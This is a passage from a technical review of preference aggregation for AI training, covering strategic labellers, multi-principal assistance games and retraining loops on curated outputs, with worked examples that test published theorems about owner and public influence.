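$$\text{const} \cdot \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The number $\kappa_i$ is larger when the labeller's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly.

The theorem about welfare puts the shortfall from the best average, ignoring logarithms, at an order of

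$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\,\kappa^* \sqrt{d/n},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second. Doubling their number means that each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

The first term also relies on a lemma that the median weight approaches the average weight as the number of labellers grows. The lemma is stated for every distribution without heavy tails, but it fails for skewed ones. Suppose a third of labellers dislike jokes, a third dislike emoji and a third dislike slang. Each labeller gives the disliked feature a weight of −3 and the other two a weight of 1. The median weight for each feature is 1, so the algorithm uses as much of all three as it can. If each feature ranges from −1 to 1, every labeller gets −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, while the opposite policy would give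 every labeller +1. The algorithm therefore violates unanimity, and recruiting more labellers in the same proportions doesn't help.

A median also stops labellers from misreporting only if they care about the result. In the model of *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), labellers want the system to adopt their own feedback, so they misreport to increase their chance of being the median.

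### Making lies costly

Another way to avoid the impossibility is to learn from choices that matter to the people who make them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) is an early attempt to apply Gibbard's theorems to AI systems that serve several people. In its model, a robot watches people act, infers what they want, and tries to maximise their total payoff. If the people care mostly about what the robot will do later, their actions work like votes. Any deterministic method that gives everyone a best strategy regardless of what others do must then be a dictatorship or limited to two outcomes.

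Fickinger and colleagues simulated two people in a small grid world, where the robot fitted one reward to both demonstrations. A person did best by demonstrating honestly when paired with one partner, but did better with a misleading demonstration when paired with another who had different goals. A follow-up, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), proves that a computer can find such misleading demonstrations efficiently for a common class of learning methods, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection. The paper mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016, which a group of pranksters taught to make racist comments within a day.

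The follow-up doesn't rely on single-peaked preferences, because the reward functions of real tasks often have several peaks. It relies on the cost of lying. Suppose each person makes one choice, which affects them directly with weight $\beta$, and the robot then makes one choice. Let $M$ be the most that any choice is worth, and $\gamma$ the smallest gap between anyone's best choice and a worse one. A lie costs at least $\beta\gamma$ and gains at most $M$, so nobody can gain by lying if

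$$\beta > M/\gamma.$$

Smaller stakes in the robot's choice also reduce the opportunities to gain by lying. When three people choose among three options by plurality vote, with random tie-breaking, a third of possible utilities give a person some opportunity to gain by lying. If people's own choices matter to them as much as the robot's, the fraction falls to a ninth.

In the first paper, having people operate the robot repeatedly can also increase what they lose by misreporting. Each person controls it for $T$ rounds, and the robot then makes one choice by plurality, counting each person's most frequent action as their vote. If each person's best action is worth less than 1 to them and exceeds their next best by more than 0.1, honesty is the best strategy when $T$ is above 20.

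That figure is for a robot that acts once after learning. If it acted a thousand times, people would need a thousand times as many rounds for the same guarantee. A chatbot answers millions of prompts. Paid annotators also usually have no use for the answers they compare, so their $\beta$ is close to zero. Users who choose between two answers to their own question have more reason to be honest, at least if the conversation continues from the answer they pick.

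## What survives when a model is retrained on outputs that two parties select?

People who choose between a model's outputs may also shape the next model, because the outputs they keep and share can end up in later training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, which makes four images for each prompt. Users enlarge the one they like, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged images. A developer who trains on JourneyDB is following users' preferences without anyone fitting a reward model.

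Curation means selecting which model outputs to train the next model on. Its effects build up when each new model produces the outputs for the next round of selection.

### Selection by a single reward

In Ferbach and colleagues' model, each round begins with a pool of $K$ outputs drawn at random from the current model $p_t$. Someone with reward function $r$ keeps one of them, choosing output $y_k$ with probability

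$$\frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + \dots + e^{r(y_K)}}.$$

For $K = 2$ this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Many such choices make up a training set, and the next model learns its distribution perfectly. An output's new probability is then its old probability times a selection weight:

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\,H_{K,r}^{p_t}(y), \qquad H_{K,r}^{p}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z_2,\dots,z_K \sim p}\left[\frac{K e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(z_2)} + \dots + e^{r(z_K)}}\right].$$

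The weight is above 1 for outputs that are selected more often than chance. When $K = 2$, it is twice the output's Borda score, computed against rival outputs drawn from the current model.

In a large pool, the sum in the denominator hardly varies from one draw to the next, so the weight approaches $e^{r(y)}$ divided by its average over the model's outputs. Each round then multiplies every probability by $e^{r(y)}$ and rescales, which after $t$ rounds gives

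$$p_t(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}.$$

This is the policy step of RLHF with optimisation strength $\beta = t$. Developers who use RLHF choose a fixed strength, whereas the loop raises it by 1 every round. Suppose a model starts with three equally likely outputs, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0. After 10 rounds, the best output has 73% of the probability and the second best has 27%. After 50 rounds, the best has 99%, even though its reward is only 0.1 higher.

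A short calculation shows why the process doesn't stop earlier. With large pools, the average of $e^r$ after one more round is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^r] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{2r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]} = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r] + \frac{\text{Var}_{p_t}(e^r)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]}.$$

The average reward keeps rising as long as the model's outputs differ in reward. It can't exceed the maximum reward, so these differences must shrink to zero. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar inequality for every pool size and show that the average tends to the highest reward the starting model could reach. If the starting model gives the top-scoring outputs positive probability, then in the limit those outputs keep their original proportions relative to each other, and the probability of all other outputs falls to zero.

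Experiments tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round an image model generated 50,000 images, and the selection step kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the image showed a plane, multiplied by 5, the model collapsed to generating planes within ten rounds. A second reward was the probability the classifier assigned to its top class for each image. This reward favours no class by design, but these probabilities are higher for some classes than others, and the class proportions became more unequal.

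### Real data limit the collapse

The proportions stayed roughly equal when the researchers trained each new model on two-thirds real photographs and one-third selected images. The average reward still rose at first, then levelled off.

The selection weight is always less than $K$. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of each training set comes from a fixed reference distribution, such as real data, and the rest comes from selected outputs. One round then multiplies an output's probability by less than $(1-\alpha)K$ before adding the reference share. If $(1-\alpha)K$ is below 1, this limits how far any output's probability can grow. For example, with pools of four ($K=4$) and 80% reference data, a model that starts at the reference distribution never makes any output more than 4 times as likely as it was at the start. Ferbach and colleagues' bound on the distance from the reference distribution has the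 same threshold.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that above this threshold, the loop approaches the same distribution from any starting model, and small changes in the reward have small effects. Without reference data, a tiny change in the reward can have a huge effect. Two outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their proportions forever, but if the reward for one of them drops by 0.01, that output eventually disappears.

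Zhao and colleagues also model disagreement among the people who select outputs by adding random noise to each candidate's score. With large pools and no reference data, the outputs that survive are those with the highest average of $e^{\text{utility}}$, which gives people who strongly like an output a lot of influence. An output with utility 5 for a tenth of people and 0 for the rest beats one with utility 2 for everybody, since the averages are about 15.7 and 7.4. However, this analysis treats disagreement as variation around a common reward, and doesn't cover two parties that each have their own reward and select at different stages.

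### An owner and a public take turns

*The Alignment Game* does cover that case. Its two principals are the owner, who develops the model, and the public, whose upvotes and shares determine which outputs stay in circulation. The owner has reward $r_O$ and the public has reward $r_P$. Each round has four steps:

1. The owner draws pools of $K$ outputs from the current model and selects from them by the same formula as before, using $r_O$.
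2. The owner trains the next model on the selected outputs, so that $p_{t+1} = p_t\,H_{K,r_O}^{p_t}$.
3. The public draws pools of $M$ outputs from the new model and selects from them using $r_P$. The selected outputs have the distribution $\hat{p}_t = p_{t+1}\,H_{M,r_P}^{p_{t+1}}$.
4. The public's selections join the dataset, and the next round begins.

Falahati and colleagues assume that the two rewards are continuous and never change, that training reproduces the selected distribution exactly, and that the original human data shrink to a negligible share of the dataset. Under these assumptions, nothing anchors the model to a fixed reference, unlike in Zhao and colleagues' stable case.

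Let $A_O$ be the set of outputs with the highest owner reward, and $A_P$ the set with the highest public reward. The long-run result depends on how these sets overlap:

| Favourites of owner and public | What survives, according to the theorems |
|---|---|
| The same set | The shared favourites |
| Overlapping sets | Only the outputs in both sets |
| No output in common | Those of the owner's favourites that the public likes best |

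In each case the surviving outputs keep their starting proportions, and the rest vanish exponentially fast. Falahati and colleagues call the first case a "consensus trap", because full agreement between developer and users destroys diversity. In the second case, outputs that only one party ranks highest disappear. In the third, they argue, the owner's first move limits what the public can choose.

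Their impossibility theorem says that whenever $A_O \ne A_P$, the loop can't meet all of these conditions:

- Full coverage: the probability of $A_O \setminus A_P$, the outputs that only the owner ranks highest, stays above some positive level in the long run, and so does the probability of $A_P \setminus A_O$.
- Symmetric influence: exchanging $r_O$ and $r_P$ leaves the long-run distribution $p_\infty$ unchanged.
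- Initial-distribution independence: any two starting models that give some probability to every region of the output space lead to the same $p_\infty$.

The paper therefore concludes that designers must accept homogeneous outputs, give one party more influence, or let the starting point determine the result.

### The stated limits form a serial dictatorship

All three rows of the table follow from one rule, which takes the owner's favourites and keeps those the public likes best. If some options are favourites of both the owner and the public, the rule keeps exactly those. The stated limits are therefore those of a serial dictatorship in which the owner chooses first.

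This explains the asymmetry. It also explains another of Falahati and colleagues' theorems, that neither party can gain by misreporting its reward, because every serial dictatorship is strategyproof.

But a serial dictatorship never achieves full coverage when the parties disagree. Every surviving output belongs to $A_O$, so the outputs that only the public ranks highest disappear. If there are no such outputs, because $A_P$ lies entirely inside $A_O$, full coverage fails by definition, since an empty set can't have positive probability. The first condition of the impossibility theorem therefore can't be met in this loop, even without the other two.

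According to the stated limits, a designer could accept both unequal influence and dependence on the starting model and still lose every output that only the public ranks highest. The result is therefore an impossibility theorem but not a trilemma, because these concessions do not guarantee diversity, even though the theorem seems to suggest that either one would.

A companion theorem, that no asymmetric sequential mechanism can meet three requirements at once, has a similar weakness. The requirements are that the result is the same whichever party goes first, that no alternative is better for both parties, and that every pair of rewards leads to a unique result regardless of the starting model. The last requirement already fails if both parties are indifferent between all outputs, because selection then leaves the starting model unchanged.

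### Do the equations lead to these limits?

The published paper states its theorems without proofs, which are in an extended version on GitHub. We can still test the stated limits by working through the four steps. The answer depends on whether the public's selections affect the next round.

Taken literally, the equations give the public's choices no effect. Step 2 calculates $p_{t+1}$ from $p_t$ and $r_O$ alone, and the next round starts from $p_{t+1}$. The public's distribution $\hat{p}_t$ goes into the dataset but never appears in a later equation. This is Ferbach and colleagues' loop with the owner's reward, so all the owner's favourites survive in their starting proportions, including those the public dislikes.

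The description in words is different, because it says that the public's selections flow into the next training set. Suppose the next round therefore starts from $\hat{p}_t$. With large pools, the owner's selection multiplies each probability by $e^{r_O(y)}$ and the public's multiplies it by $e^{r_P(y)}$. After $t$ rounds, the data have the distribution

$$q_t(y) \propto q_0(y)\,e^{t\,(r_O(y) + r_P(y))}.$$

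This formula is symmetric in the two rewards. The outputs with the highest sum of rewards survive, and neither party dictates the result.

An example with three outputs separates the possibilities. The owner and the public have opposite favourites, but both like a compromise almost as much:

| | Owner's favourite | Compromise | Public's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
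| Public's reward | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Share after five rounds, with feedback from the public | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Share after five rounds, without it | 62% | 38% | 0.4% |
| Long-run share according to the theorem | 100% | 0% | 0% |

All three outputs start equally likely, and the pools are large. Without feedback from the public, the owner's favourite eventually reaches 100%, as the theorem predicts. With feedback, the compromise wins quickly. The theorem for parties with no favourite in common is therefore wrong for this example if the public's choices count.

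The other two rows of the earlier table still hold when the public's selections feed back into training. An output that both parties rank highest has the highest possible sum, so whenever such outputs exist, only they survive.

### The impossibility holds for a different reason

Full coverage becomes possible when the loop maximises the sum of the parties' rewards, but an output that only the owner ranks highest must tie for the largest sum with one that only the public ranks highest. If the compromise output is removed from the example, the other two tie at 1. If each starts at 50% of the data, each stays at 50% for ever, so both survive. Exchanging the parties' rewards makes no difference.

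But the result now depends on the starting point. Outputs with the same sum grow by the same factor every round, so a starting split of 90% to 10% also lasts for ever. Whenever full coverage holds, initial-distribution independence must fail. The impossibility theorem's conclusion is therefore true of this version of the loop too, but it follows from the conflict between these two conditions, and symmetric influence is again not needed.

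Coverage of this kind is also too fragile to be useful. If either party's reward for the public's favourite rises by 0.01, the model eventually produces only that output, as in the single-reward loop.

The truthfulness theorem fails if the loop maximises the sum. Suppose the owner in the example exaggerates and selects as if its favourite were worth 3. The sums become 3, 1.8 and 1, so the owner's favourite wins and the owner gets 1 instead of 0.9. If the public also exaggerates, the sums are 3, 1.8 and 3. From an even start, the data then settle at half for each party's favourite, and a selected output is worth 0.5 on average to each party, less than the 0.9 each got from the compromise when both were honest.

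Step 4 of Falahati and colleagues' loop adds the public's selections to the old data instead of replacing it, which neither calculation takes into account. If every round adds a batch of the same size and the owner draws from the whole dataset, the outputs with the highest sum still win, but much more slowly. In the long run, an output whose sum is 0.8 below the best loses share roughly as $n^{-0.55}$, where $n$ is the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds would cut its share by a factor of about 13. The exponential rates in the theorems hold only if new data replaces the old.

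### When it helps to go first

With large pools and feedback from the public, the order in which the parties select has only a limited effect, because multiplying by $e^{r_O}$ and then by $e^{r_P}$ gives the same result as the reverse. Falahati (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, a master's thesis on the same loop, concludes instead that the order "plays a critical role". The model does lean towards the owner within each round, since the owner trains it before the public has selected anything. In the example with two tied outputs, the data are split evenly after the public's selection, but the model gives the owner's favourite 73% of the time. This lean doesn't build up, because the public's selection undoes it every round.

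Small pools make the order matter more. The exponential weight is an approximation, and Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that its error shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log K / K}$ as the pool size $K$ grows. They study a different loop, in which the reward used for each selection is chosen at random, but the bound applies to any bounded reward. For pools of two, we can calculate the exact weights. With those weights, the compromise in the three-output example still wins, but more slowly, reaching 82% after five rounds.

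When a contest is close, the party that selects first can win. Suppose the two tied outputs each start with half the data, and the pools again have two outputs. The owner's favourite has 50.6% of the data after one full round and 51.3% after two, and its lead keeps growing until it takes over. To cancel this advantage, the public would have to value its own favourite about 0.07 more. The first-mover advantage is far smaller than the power to rule out everything except one's own favourites.

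Finite samples could give the owner a more serious advantage. The formulas assume that the public can select even a very rare output. But if the owner's selection makes an output so rare that it never appears in the sample the public sees from the new model, the public can't bring it back. An owner with strong preferences could then get close to the dictatorship that the theorems describe, though the cause would be the sample size. Possible remedies, which don't follow from the theorems, are to show the public more outputs or let it select before the owner does.

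### An experiment with circles

Falahati and colleagues simulated the loop with points in a plane. Each party values every point inside its own circle of radius 1 at 1, and a point outside it at $-2(d - 1)$, where $d$ is the distance from the circle's centre. The owner's circle is centred at (0, 0) and the public's at (0, 0), (1.5, 0) or (3, 0), so the circles are identical, overlapping or separate.

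The simulation starts with 1,000 points spread evenly over a 10-by-10 square. In each of 100 rounds, the owner selects 100 points, and a Gaussian mixture model trained on them generates 200 new ones. The public then selects 50 of the new points to add to the data. The owner's selection uses a temperature of 0.5, which amounts to doubling the owner's reward. The paper doesn't give a temperature for the public's selection.

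When the circles were identical, the points gathered inside the shared circle, and when the circles overlapped, the points gathered in the overlap. The second result shows that the public's selections influence later rounds in this simulation, because otherwise the points would have spread over the owner's whole circle. We can't tell from it whether the loop acts as a serial dictatorship or maximises the sum, since either would put the points in the overlap.

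When the circles are separate, Falahati and colleagues report that the points settled in the part of the owner's circle that the public prefers. They take this as confirmation of their theorem, which predicts the point (1, 0), on the edge of the owner's circle facing the public's. But the sum of the rewards also has a maximum there. At (1, 0) the owner's reward is 1 and the public's is −2, for a total of −1. At (2, 0), on the facing edge of the public's circle, the values are reversed and the total is again −1. Everywhere else the total is lower, and on the line between the two points it is −2. If both parties select at the same temperature, maximizing the sum predicts a tie between the two points, so a run that ends near (1, 0) doesn't show whether the theorem or the sum explains the result.

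The sample sizes also favour the owner in this tie. If selection follows $e^{r/0.5}$ and the data contain both points equally often, the owner's selection favours (1, 0) over (2, 0) by a factor of $e^6$, or about 400. A model that learned this exactly would generate an average of only about 0.5 points near (2, 0) in a sample of 200, so in many rounds the public would have nothing to select on its own side.

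The simulation departs from the theory in two other ways. Its reward drops from 1 to 0 at the edge of each circle, whereas the theorems assume continuous rewards. The original points also never become negligible, and after 100 rounds they still make up a sixth of the data (1,000 of 6,000 points).

The experiment would be informative with a small change, in which both parties select at the same temperature, every point inside a party's circle is worth 0, and the penalty outside grows with the square of the distance from the edge. The rewards would then be continuous, and the theorem would still predict (1, 0). But the sum of the rewards would have a single maximum at (1.5, 0), halfway between the circles, where neither party is fully satisfied. If points gathered there, they would count against the serial dictatorship.

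### An experiment with sentence lengths

The second experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and preferences about the number of words in a response. It started with 10,000 sentences of Wikipedia text from the WikiText-2 dataset. In each round, the owner selected 1,000 sentences, and the researchers trained GPT-2 on them for two passes. The model then generated 2,000 responses, and the public selected 1,000 of those.

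| Case | Owner prefers | Public prefers | Reported average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same favourites | 4 words | 4 words | 4 words, within 10 rounds |
| Overlapping | 2–4 words | 4–6 words | Around 3–4 words |
| Separate | 1–3 words | 5–6 words | Around 4 words |

The third result is a problem for the theorem. If the owner wants at most three words and dictates the outcome, responses should settle at three words, the longest of the lengths the owner ranks highest. Instead, they average around four words, which is outside both parties' ranges and looks more like a compromise.

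However, the paper gives two versions of the settings. The preferences in the table come from the description of the experiment, but the caption of the results chart gives the owner's preference in the third case as 3–4 words. Four words would then be the owner's favourite length closest to the public's range, as the theorem predicts. The caption also gives different ranges for the second case, 1–3 words for the owner and 3–5 for the public.

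Even with settled ranges, an average length would be weak evidence. If half the responses had three words and half had five, the average would be four, but no response would be a compromise, and each party would get a length it likes half the time. The full distribution of lengths would show whether the responses had converged on a compromise, kept both parties' preferred lengths, or matched the owner's preference.

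## Can another way of selecting outputs keep diversity, equal influence and stability together?

When an owner and a public take turns selecting from the same outputs, each output's two selection weights multiply, so one party's strong dislike can eliminate the other's favourite. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati and colleagues study a loop in which each selection uses the reward of only one party, chosen at random. This averages the two weights instead of multiplying them, which can let both parties' favourites survive.

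### Drawing one reward at random

For each selection, the developers draw a pool of outputs from the current model $p_t$. With probability $q$ they select by party 1's reward $r_1$, and otherwise by party 2's reward $r_2$. The number $q$ could be party 1's share of the users, or a deliberate choice about how much influence it gets. With large pools, the next model is

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\left[q\,\frac{e^{r_1(y)}}{Z_1} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(y)}}{Z_2}\right], \qquad Z_i = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_i}].$$

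The bracket is the output's multiplier for that round.

Suppose there are two outputs, X and Y. X is worth 2 to party 1 and 0 to party 2, Y is worth the reverse, and $q = 1/2$. If X starts with 90% of the probability, its first multiplier is 0.85 and Y's is 2.33. Y grows quickly because it is rare and party 2 strongly favours it whenever it appears in a pool. X's share falls to 77%, then 63%, then 56%, and approaches 50%.

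This example meets all three conditions of the two-party impossibility theorem. Each party's favourite keeps half the probability, swapping the parties' rewards changes nothing, and every starting model that can produce both outputs leads to the same result. So the impossibility doesn't hold for every loop that selects by the Bradley–Terry formula.

### How much each party gets

The general result concerns two sets of outputs, $S_1$ and $S_2$, where $S_i$ contains everything within $\varepsilon$ of party $i$'s highest reward. It needs these conditions:

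- The sets don't overlap, and the starting model gives each of them some probability.
- In every round, all outputs outside both sets have multipliers below some fixed number less than 1.
- Every output in $S_2$ is worth at least $\Delta_1 - \varepsilon$ less to party 1 than its best output, and every output in $S_1$ is worth at least $\Delta_2 - \varepsilon$ less to party 2 than its best.

The second condition makes everything outside the two sets disappear exponentially fast. The third limits what Falahati and colleagues call leakage, which is the help that one party's selections give to the other party's set. They measure it by

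$$\kappa_i = e^{-(\Delta_i - 2\varepsilon)}.$$

Let $a$ be the share of $S_1$ once everything else has gone. When party 1 selects, at least $a/(a + \kappa_1(1-a))$ of the selected outputs come from $S_1$. Party 1 makes a fraction $q$ of the selections, so a positive share can stay constant only if

$$a \ge \frac{q\,a}{a + \kappa_1(1-a)}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a \ge \frac{q - \kappa_1}{1 - \kappa_1}.$$

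The same argument for party 2 gives $a \le q/(1-\kappa_2)$. If $q$ lies between $\kappa_1$ and $1 - \kappa_2$, neither set can disappear, and as the gaps grow, the share of $S_1$ approaches $q$.

For X and Y, both leakage factors are $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, so at $q = 1/2$ the bounds are 42% and 58%. The exact solution for other weights gives X 63% of the selections when $q = 0.6$ and 89% when $q = 0.8$, and Y's share falls to zero once $q$ exceeds 0.88. The larger party therefore gets a share of the selections greater than its weight.

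Exaggeration has a limited effect here. If party 1 selects as if X were worth far more than 2, X's share rises from 50% to at most 58%, because party 2 still makes half the selections. In a loop that maximises the sum of the rewards, the same exaggeration would raise X's share to 100%.

### The bargaining interpretation

John Nash's bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. The weighted version raises each gain to a power that reflects that party's influence.

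Falahati and colleagues apply it to mixtures that use a distribution $P_1$ on $S_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and a distribution $P_2$ on $S_2$ otherwise. They set each party's fallback at what it would get if the model used only the other party's distribution. Party 1's gain is then proportional to $\alpha$ and party 2's to $1-\alpha$, so the weighted product is proportional to

$$\alpha^q (1-\alpha)^{1-q}.$$

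Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives $q/\alpha = (1-q)/(1-\alpha)$, so $\alpha = q$. The loop approaches this split when leakage vanishes and each reward is constant within each set.

The theorem compares only mixtures of the two sets, and among these the answer is $q$ regardless of the sizes of the rewards. It doesn't rule out the parties finding a better agreement that isn't such a mixture.

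### A compromise can die out

Add a compromise C worth 1.4 to both parties. When X and Y each have half the probability, C's multiplier is

$$\frac{e^{1.4}}{(e^2 + 1)/2} \approx \frac{4.06}{4.19} \approx 0.97.$$

C's probability therefore falls toward zero, though slowly. If all three outputs start equally likely, it is still 20% after 20 rounds but less than 2% after 100. The remaining mixture of X and Y gives each party a payoff of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. Both would do better if the model always produced C. With fallbacks of 0, the product of the gains is 1.96 for C and 1 for the mixture, so the loop does not reach the Nash solution once C is available.

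The loop makes this mistake because it averages $e^r$ instead of $r$. It treats an even chance of 2 or 0 as equivalent to a guaranteed $\ln((e^2+1)/2) \approx 1.43$. If C is worth more than that to both parties, only C survives. The parties then get a better result, but full coverage fails because the outputs that only one of them ranks highest disappear. Selecting the reward at random therefore avoids the impossibility for some pairs of preferences but not others.

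Stronger preferences make this problem worse. If X is worth 10 to one party and 0 to the other, and Y is the reverse, C survives only if both parties value it above 9.31, although the mixture gives each only 5 on average. The result resembles random dictatorship, which never returns a compromise that nobody ranks first.

Falahati and colleagues set conditions that exclude a compromise whose multiplier stays above 1. They treat such a compromise as an additional set of outputs that the analysis should include, which is reasonable mathematically. But to know whether diversity will survive, a developer then has to know in advance which compromises the model can produce.

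### What happens when the favourites move closer together?

An experiment with points in a plane shows the change from two clusters to one. Each party's reward is minus the squared distance from its favourite point. In every round, the researchers sampled 100 candidates, made 500 random selections from them with equal weights, and fitted a new model to the selections. The model was a single Gaussian for the first nine rounds and a mixture of two Gaussians after that.

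Both clusters survived when the favourite points were far apart, but they merged into a compromise as the points moved closer, with a clear transition at a distance of about 2.

The multipliers explain why. Suppose the favourites are a distance $D$ apart and the model produces only their midpoint. A point at a small distance $x$ from the midpoint, along the line between the favourites, has the multiplier

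$$e^{-x^2}\cosh(Dx) \approx 1 + \left(\frac{D^2}{2} - 1\right)x^2,$$

if selection uses a temperature of 1. This exceeds 1 when $D > \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the cluster splits. At $D = 2$, the two resulting clusters are already within 0.05 of the parties' favourite points, which fits the reported transition.

In the main version of the experiment, avoiding collapse preserves diversity but leaves both parties worse off on average than before any retraining. Their favourites were at (2, 2) and (8, 8), and the starting model was a cloud around the midpoint, (5, 5). Each party's average reward at the start was −24, calculated from the cloud's stated spread. It falls to −36 if half the points end up at each favourite. Always producing the midpoint would give each party −18.

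### Why the loop forgets where it started

With large pools, each round increases the function

$$F(p) = q \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r_1}] + (1-q)\log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r_2}].$$

The function is concave, so it has no lower local peaks where the loop could get stuck. An output's multiplier is the derivative of $F$ with respect to that output's probability.

The information theorist Thomas Cover used the same update to choose investments in *An Algorithm for Maximizing Expected Log Investment Return* (March 1984), listed in his *Selected Papers on Portfolio Theory*. An investor divides money among stocks whose returns depend on the market outcome. Cover's rule multiplies each stock's share by the average ratio of its return to the portfolio's return. In the retraining loop, outputs correspond to stocks, and the two parties to two market outcomes with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$. The "return" on output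 $y$ when party $i$ selects is $e^{r_i(y)}$.

A short argument shows that $F$ never falls. Let $s_i(y) = p_t(y)e^{r_i(y)}/Z_i$ be the distribution of party $i$'s selections, and write $q_1 = q$ and $q_2 = 1-q$. Since the logarithm is concave,

$$F(p_{t+1}) - F(p_t) = \sum_i q_i \log \sum_y s_i(y)\frac{p_{t+1}(y)}{p_t(y)} \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i \sum_y s_i(y)\log\frac{p_{t+1}(y)}{p_t(y)}.$$

The selections add up to the new model, $\sum_i q_i s_i = p_{t+1}$, so the right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the old one, which is never negative. ∎

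*Variance Reduction Methods for Dirichlet Expectations* (2026) restates Cover's convergence result. The function's value rises to its maximum from any starting point that gives every option some weight, and the weights approach a unique solution if the possible return vectors span as many dimensions as there are options.

The two parties supply only two return vectors, so this uniqueness test can succeed only with two outputs, such as X and Y. With more outputs, the maximiser may still be unique, as it is when C is worth 1.4. In general, the maximum fixes the averages $\mathbb{E}[e^{r_1}]$ and $\mathbb{E}[e^{r_2}]$, but several distributions may produce them.

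Rewordings are the most common example. If each party values two versions of X equally, the versions always have the same multiplier, so their proportions relative to each other never change. The same happens within each set in Falahati and colleagues' case where rewards are constant inside a set. In such cases the long-run result doesn't depend on the starting shares of each party's favourites, but it does depend on the starting proportions of the different wordings, so the loop doesn't strictly meet the condition of independence from the starting model. This failure seems harmless if the versions really are equivalent to both parties. A tie is less harmless when the compromise in the earlier example is worth exactly 1.43, because the long-run share of C then depends on the starting model.

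$F$ also gives the loop a more general bargaining interpretation, because it is the logarithm of a weighted Nash product in which party $i$'s utility is $e^{r_i}$ and its fallback utility is zero. This interpretation covers all outputs, including compromises, but it requires us to accept $e^{r_i}$ as the measure of what party $i$ gains.

### Selecting from pairs gives a different result

These results rely on large pools, and the standard Bradley–Terry case of choosing between two outputs behaves differently. In a comparison of X with Y, party 1 picks X 88% of the time and party 2 picks it 12% of the time. With equal weights, X wins exactly half the comparisons, so its share doesn't move:

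| Pool size | Share of X after one round, from 90% | Long-run share of X |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 86% | 50% |
| Very large | 77% | 50% |

With pairs, the result therefore again depends on the starting point. Unequal weights are worse for diversity. If party 1 makes 60% of the selections, X is selected in 58% of its comparisons with Y and eventually replaces it. Being rare becomes an advantage in larger pools. For example, a single Y among nine copies of X makes up a tenth of the pool but gets about 45% of party 2's selections.

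Compromises do better when outputs are compared in pairs. If C is worth 1.4 to both parties, it wins 58% of its comparisons with either favourite, so it replaces both. In this example, it does so whenever it is worth more than 1, which is exactly when both parties prefer it to the mixture on average. The size of the pool can therefore determine whether the model offers a compromise or keeps both sides' favourites.

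### Experiments with images and text

Falahati and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10 for 25 rounds, generating and selecting as many images per round as Ferbach and colleagues did. Each preference rewarded images of one of the ten classes. The results below include the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the generated images, as a group, are more like real photographs. Class entropy is 0 when all images belong to one class and 2.30 when all ten are equally common.

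| Preferences and weights | FID | Class entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100.0 | 0.03 |
| Two, 10% and 90% | 90.1 | 0.01 |
| Two, 20% and 80% | 85.3 | 0.11 |
| Two, 30% and 70% | 83.2 | 0.04 |
| Two, 40% and 60% | 80.2 | 0.79 |
| Two, equal | 77.6 | 1.10 |
| Three, equal | 64.2 | 1.36 |
| Four, equal | 44.5 | 1.67 |
| Five, equal | 35.9 | 1.69 |

More preferences gave more diverse images, as expected. Part of the improvement in FID is almost automatic, though, because FID compares the generated images with photographs of all ten classes, and rewarding five classes covers more of them than rewarding two.

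The unequal weights are harder to reconcile with the theory. A 30–70 split between two classes would have an entropy of 0.61. The measured value of 0.04 means that all classes except the most common one made up less than 1% of the images, so the smaller party's favourite class nearly disappeared. In the large-pool model with two outputs, a party with 30% of the selections loses its favourite only if the reward gap is below about 0.85. Either the rewards in this experiment had a small effect on selection, or imperfect training removed the rarer class. In the simpler experiment with points in a plane, the clusters' shares followed the weights closely.

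A test with GPT-2 used two rewards, each of which fell by one for every word by which the output's length differed from a target. Over 20 rounds with equal weights, the entropy of the output lengths stayed higher when the two targets were further apart. Falahati and colleagues interpret this as the model keeping a broad range of lengths instead of settling on one compromise. But with these rewards, the large-pool theory predicts that half the outputs end up at each target, which would give the same entropy however far apart the targets are. The higher entropy may therefore come from slow convergence or imprecise control of length, and it doesn't show how many outputs satisfied either party.

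They also retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds with one reward for helpfulness and another for safety. Selecting outputs by only one reward made them worse on the other. Randomly choosing between the two rewards kept both helpfulness and safety at competitive levels and preserved more varied wording. This experiment is closer to how developers train chatbots, although both rewards came from automated models rather than from groups of people who disagreed.

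### Real data can keep a loop stable

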